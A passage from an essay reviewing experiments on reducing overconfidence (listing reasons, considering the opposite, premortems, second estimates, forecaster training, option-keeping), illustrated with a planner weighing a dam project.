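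| | Without listing reasons | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

After volunteers listed reasons, their confidence fell by only 2.3 points, and the rest of the improvement in calibration came from more accurate answers. The gain in accuracy was small enough to be luck, but the fall in confidence probably wasn't. Volunteers said "100%" less often, but they were still too sure of answers to which they gave a probability of 90% or more. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in these answers, which a planner would call certain.

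In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Overconfidence barely changed among those who wrote a reason for their answer (9.8 points before, 9.4 after), presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. Overconfidence fell from 7.4 points to 5.2 among those who wrote a reason against, and from 6.7 to 5.7 among those who wrote both.

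Koriat and colleagues concluded that only writing reasons against had helped, but their evidence for "only" is rather weak. Their calibration score, which averages the squared gaps between stated probabilities and hit rates, fell by 0.006 both in the group that wrote reasons against and in the group that wrote reasons for and against. Only the first group's fall was statistically significant, but that is a poor basis for concluding that only one method works. A further group of 44 people, who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, did not improve, which supports the conclusion somewhat better.

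Arguing against oneself seems to be hard. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people asked to write reasons against their answers because they mostly wrote reasons in favour, though including them didn't change the result. In the first experiment, Koriat and colleagues found that confidence in an answer rose with the strength of the first reason for choosing it (a correlation of 0.66) but had practically no correlation with the strength of the reasons against it. Looking for objections may have made people less sure in general without making them doubt the particular answers that faced the best objections. A planner who lists flaws in the dam still has to work out which ones are serious.

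Two of the researchers later doubted that remedies like this improve self-knowledge. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein wrote in *Categorical Confidence* (1983) that the few procedures that had worked seemed "directive". Someone asked to list objections may just infer that the experimenter wants lower confidence ratings. That would still help an overconfident planner, but it would make matters worse for the Canadian analysts, who were already underconfident.

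### Considering the opposite

A planner may judge studies less strictly when they agree with her. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a remedy for this bias in two experiments with 150 people. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters murder, one with evidence that it does and one with evidence that it doesn't. People who received no special instructions tended to find the study they agreed with more convincing, and their views grew stronger.

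Asking a second group to be as objective and unbiased as possible didn't help. The researchers told a third group to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side, and this largely removed the bias. In the other experiment, people chose questions to find out whether someone was an extravert, and considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be fair.

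The water planner could ask whether she would accept the methods of a pro-dam river study if it had favoured the smaller works. That specific question would probably help her more than a general resolution to be less certain. But the experiment measured even-handedness rather than accuracy, since it couldn't determine who was right about the death penalty. Treating two studies alike is also a mistake if one is better than the other.

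### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem for teams that are about to commit to a plan. The leader tells the team to imagine that they have carried out the plan and it has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. The team members then read their reasons out in turn, and the leader looks for ways to strengthen the plan. People who would feel disloyal saying that the plan might fail can more comfortably explain a failure they have been asked to imagine.

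In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins compared the premortem with other ways of reviewing a plan. In their experiment, which Collins describes in *The premortem*, 178 university students worked under one of five conditions to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons did. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

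That recovery is reasonable if the solutions are good. A planner who imagines the reservoir filling with silt, and then adds gates to flush it out, has a better dam and can be surer of it. But she may also be reassured by solutions that wouldn't work. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because the students rated a plan on paper, with no outcome to check their ratings against. For the same reason, it can't show that the lower confidence was more accurate, since a technique that made people doubt every plan, good or bad, would have produced the same result.

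### Making a second estimate

Averaging several people's guesses usually gives a better answer than one person's guess, because some errors cancel out. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked whether one person could get the same benefit by disagreeing with herself. They had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half then followed four steps.

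1. Assume that the first estimate is wrong.
2. Think of a few reasons why it might be.
3. Decide whether those reasons suggest that it was too high or too low.
4. Make a second estimate on that basis.

The other students just estimated the dates again. Averaging the two estimates cut the typical error by 4.1% for students who followed the steps and by 0.3% for the others. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's would have cut it by 7.1%. About a quarter of the students who followed the steps became less accurate.

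The second estimate can be quite poor and still help. Suppose a dam will cost $1.5 billion and the planner's first estimate is $1.2 billion. Any second estimate between $1.2 billion and $2.4 billion brings the average closer to the truth. At $2.4 billion, the average is $1.8 billion, as far off as her first estimate. She gains most when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, but this happened in only 13.6% of cases even with the four steps. If she forgets about silt in both estimates, averaging won't correct the omission.

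White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the same data and found no benefit from the special steps. Students who weren't given those steps had repeated their first estimate on 20% of the questions, compared with under 1% for students who were. Herzog and Hertwig had taken each student's median improvement over the 40 questions, and repeated answers, which count as no improvement, can make that median zero. For example, if 17 answers improve, 15 get worse and 8 stay the same, the median improvement is zero however large the 17 gains are. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. It fell by an average of 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 to 126.

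Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, replied that the purpose of the steps was to get people to change their answers, so a measure shouldn't ignore whether they do. But they conceded that the advantage depends on how one measures accuracy. An advantage that disappears under another reasonable measure is a weak reason for the planner to follow four steps instead of just guessing again.

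The simpler finding, that averaging two guesses from one person helps, has held up better. Steegen (2014) confirmed it in a large preregistered replication (one whose analysis plan was published in advance), whether the second guess came immediately or later. But people have to actually average their guesses, and Herzog and Hertwig (2014) note in *Think Twice and Then* that it is unclear when they do so without prompting.

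The third of the four steps may even do harm. Gaertig and Simmons (2021) ran nine preregistered studies with 8,465 participants for *The Psychology of Second Guesses*. Some participants had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again. This made them more likely to give a more extreme second guess, such as an even higher percentage when the first was already high. Suppose someone guesses that 70% of survey respondents have a Twitter account, when 65% do. If she decides her guess was too low and says 80%, the average of her two guesses is 75%, which is further from the truth than her first guess.

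For most questions, asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low reduced the benefit of averaging their two guesses, and sometimes removed or reversed it. It helped only when the correct answer was extreme. This is probably because a person who guesses afresh draws again on everything she knows, while a person who has to pick a direction starts from her first guess and has little idea which way to go. In an illustration by Gaertig and Simmons, averaging beats the first guess 64% of the time when the person guesses afresh and 44% when she has to pick a direction. A planner who wants to check her cost estimate would do better to put the figure away and work out a new one, or to ask a colleague.

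### Training

Practice with feedback can also reduce overconfidence. Koriat and colleagues describe an experiment in which 12 people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and learned after every session how well calibrated they had been. Their overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0, with nearly all of the drop coming after the first round of feedback. But the improvement didn't carry over to questions with different content. Perhaps they had learned to lower their stated confidence slightly for one kind of question.

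The best evidence that training can help with real forecasts comes from the tournament that the Good Judgment Project entered. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The most effective module took about 45 minutes. It taught people to look at similar past cases, average several estimates, and watch for traps such as overconfidence. The table gives Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life. (The researchers used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so these are half their figures.)

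| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, first year | 0.200 | 0.180 |
| In a team, first year | 0.165 | 0.150 |
| Alone, second year | 0.195 | 0.180 |
| In a team, second year | 0.160 | 0.140 |

Training improved scores by 8% to 13%, and working in a team improved them by 17% to 22%. The pattern was similar in most other periods, although trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week of questions in the second year. Training reduced overconfidence and also made forecasters better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. Friedman's two-minute warning to officials, by contrast, worked almost entirely by making them more cautious.

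Everyone in the trained group received all of the training, so it is hard to know which part worked. The volunteers also knew they would be scored on dozens of questions that closed within about three months on average. A planner could use the same habits to forecast river flow, but she will never get that kind of practice on large dams.

Even a good habit can fail on a particular question. In 2011 the tournament asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone before the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the usual rate for such events, and gradually lowered their estimates. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on that question than untrained people working alone.

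### Too much doubt

A remedy that lowers everyone's confidence will make some people underconfident. In 1987, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave students practice questions that looked easy but were hard, then told them how badly they had done. The students were underconfident on the next set of questions. Feedback had a similar effect on the trainee doctors who became less confident in their correct diagnoses.

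Overcorrection may depend on what people think about when they doubt themselves. *Known Unknowns* (2015) attributes much overconfidence to people neglecting evidence they don't have. It proposes asking them to list missing information that would help them answer. In experiments, this reduced overconfidence more than asking them to consider the alternative. It lowered confidence on subjects where people had been too sure, but not where they were well calibrated or underconfident.

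A plausible reason for the difference is that almost anyone can invent an argument against a correct answer, but someone who knows a subject well will struggle to list important things she doesn't know about it. The planner might list few unknowns about next month's river flow and many about the region's need for water in eighty years. Her list could still mislead her, because she won't be able to name some of the most important gaps.

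### Keeping options open too readily

Doubt can also lead people to choose a plan they can undo, or to put off choosing. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely (2004) found that people will give up money to keep options that are worth nothing. Participants played a computer game with three doors and 100 clicks. Clicking a door took them into a room, and each further click there earned a few cents. The rooms paid the same on average, so every move between them wasted a click.

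In one version, a door shrank whenever the player clicked elsewhere, and disappeared after 15 such clicks unless the player returned to it. Players in this version switched rooms much more often, to save doors they didn't need. Ariely later wrote that this cost them about 15% of their earnings. Players still did it when they knew what the rooms paid, and even when a single click would bring a lost door back. Option value can't justify that last result, because players who can reopen a door at will don't lose an option when it disappears.

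The stakes were only a few dollars, and the options were worthless by design. Players who don't know what is behind a door have a good reason to look, just as the planner has a good reason to study a river that nobody has measured. Still, the experiment shows that wanting to keep a plan available is poor evidence that it's worth keeping. If the planner pays every year to keep her right to build on a second site, she should be able to name something she might learn that would lead her to build there.

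Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert's *Decisions and Revisions* (2002) studied how people feel about choices they can reverse. Photography students made two prints and had to give one up. Some could swap prints during the next few days, while for others the choice was final. The students who couldn't swap liked their print more. Other people who were asked to predict these feelings didn't foresee the difference. Gilbert later reported that about two-thirds of students preferred a course that would let them change their minds.

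Gilbert and Ebert suggest that people make the best of what they can't change. Their study measured satisfaction, not whether anyone had picked the better print. Satisfaction may be all that matters for a print on a bedroom wall, but a region doesn't benefit from its planner growing fond of a dam. A planner who can still change course may be less content partly because she is still looking for faults, which is useful if the plan has any.

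Steven Levitt (2021), in *Heads or Tails*, ran a much larger experiment on major personal decisions. People who couldn't decide whether to do something like quit a job or end a relationship tossed a virtual coin on a website, more than 20,000 times in all. Among those facing important decisions, people whose toss favored a change were more likely to make one, and reported being happier six months later, than people whose toss favored carrying on as before. Because the tosses were random, the difference can't come from happier people being more willing to change.

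Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices, but his evidence has limits. The participants had volunteered, many didn't answer the later surveys, and those who did knew how their coin had landed and may have wanted to believe it was right. They were also undecided. If someone is torn about leaving her job, and leaving usually turns out better, then she probably gives too much weight to staying. The result doesn't apply to someone who is already sure she should leave. Staying also isn't the same as keeping options open, because many people who leave a job can find another, but they can't get back the years they spent in a bad one.

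### What certainty is good for

People sometimes defend overconfidence by arguing that it makes success more likely. A team that is sure its dam is the best plan may work harder and win more support than one that is often reminded of the 30% chance that the smaller works were better. If so, calibration would have a drawback that Brier scores don't measure.

Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore (2015) tested whether optimism improves performance in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*. Their participants recommended more optimism to people carrying out a decision than to people still making one, which makes sense if optimism works by increasing effort. The researchers then led some people to expect to do well, and others to expect to do badly, at tasks such as a maths test or finding the character Waldo in crowded pictures. Optimism made people persist for longer, but it improved their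 results less than other participants predicted.

These were short tasks, and extra persistence might matter more over the ten years it takes to build a dam. Even then, it would be a reason for the builders to be confident after the decision. The planner choosing between the dam and the smaller works doesn't get this benefit from confidence, because she can put the same effort into whichever she picks.

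The second half of the argument requires that certainty persuade people. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range, stated a probability, or said that one outcome was more likely than another. When participants had to choose between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice expressed uncertainty.

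So a planner can tell the minister, in a firm voice, that there is a 70% chance the dam is the best plan. Sounding hesitant would hurt her more than giving the true figure. This may not hold in a ministry, because participants in these studies had no stake in a particular answer and no rival adviser was competing for the same budget. The studies still weaken the claim that listeners always demand certainty.

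### A trigger or a fixed rule

None of these experiments used a feeling of certainty to trigger the procedure. The volunteers in *Reasons for Confidence* listed reasons for every question in the second set, however sure they felt. Herzog and Hertwig's students re-estimated all 40 dates, and the tournament's training came before its forecasts. Teams normally run a premortem at a fixed point in a project. Levitt's study came closest, but the feeling involved was indecision. The successes therefore support a rule such as "list reasons against every major plan", but they don't show that a planner gains anything by using the procedure only for plans she feels sure about.

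Some results from the tournament suggest that a forecaster might do better by doubting her own certainty. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time. Someone who says 100% and is right 70% of the time has a Brier score of 0.30, which she could improve to 0.21 by saying 70%. Mellers and colleagues attribute the errors to forecasters who became certain early and didn't update. The most accurate group, whom the researchers had picked for their earlier scores, made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, while people in ordinary teams made 1.6. A reminder to revisit any forecast of 100% would take little effort and would target the worst-calibrated answers.

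Other results favour a fixed rule. A planner can't feel certain about a plan until she has formed a view, so a rule triggered by certainty always takes effect after that point. Listing all the reasons before choosing an answer reduced overconfidence by 6.3 points, while writing one objection after choosing reduced it by 2.2. Timing may not explain the difference, because the first procedure was also much more thorough, and the group of 44 who wrote reasons before choosing got no benefit from the order alone. A trigger that responds only to certainty also can't correct someone who is too doubtful, whereas a second estimate can move in either direction.

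By the measure White and Antonakis used in the dispute over averaging, students who were free to repeat their first answer gained as much as those who had to change nearly all of theirs. White and Antonakis suggest that people may have some sense of when they can't improve on a first answer. If the answers students repeated were the ones they felt surest of, forcing students to doubt such answers achieved nothing. Nobody recorded how sure the students felt, so this is only a possibility, but it's the opposite of what we would expect if certainty were a warning sign.

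A simple, direct test would compare three groups. The first would list reasons against every answer, the second only against answers they had rated at 90% or more, and the third against the same number of randomly chosen answers. If the second group improved more than the third, certainty would be a useful signal for when to check. If the two improved equally, the benefit would come from checking itself, and the planner could choose what to check based on how much was at stake.
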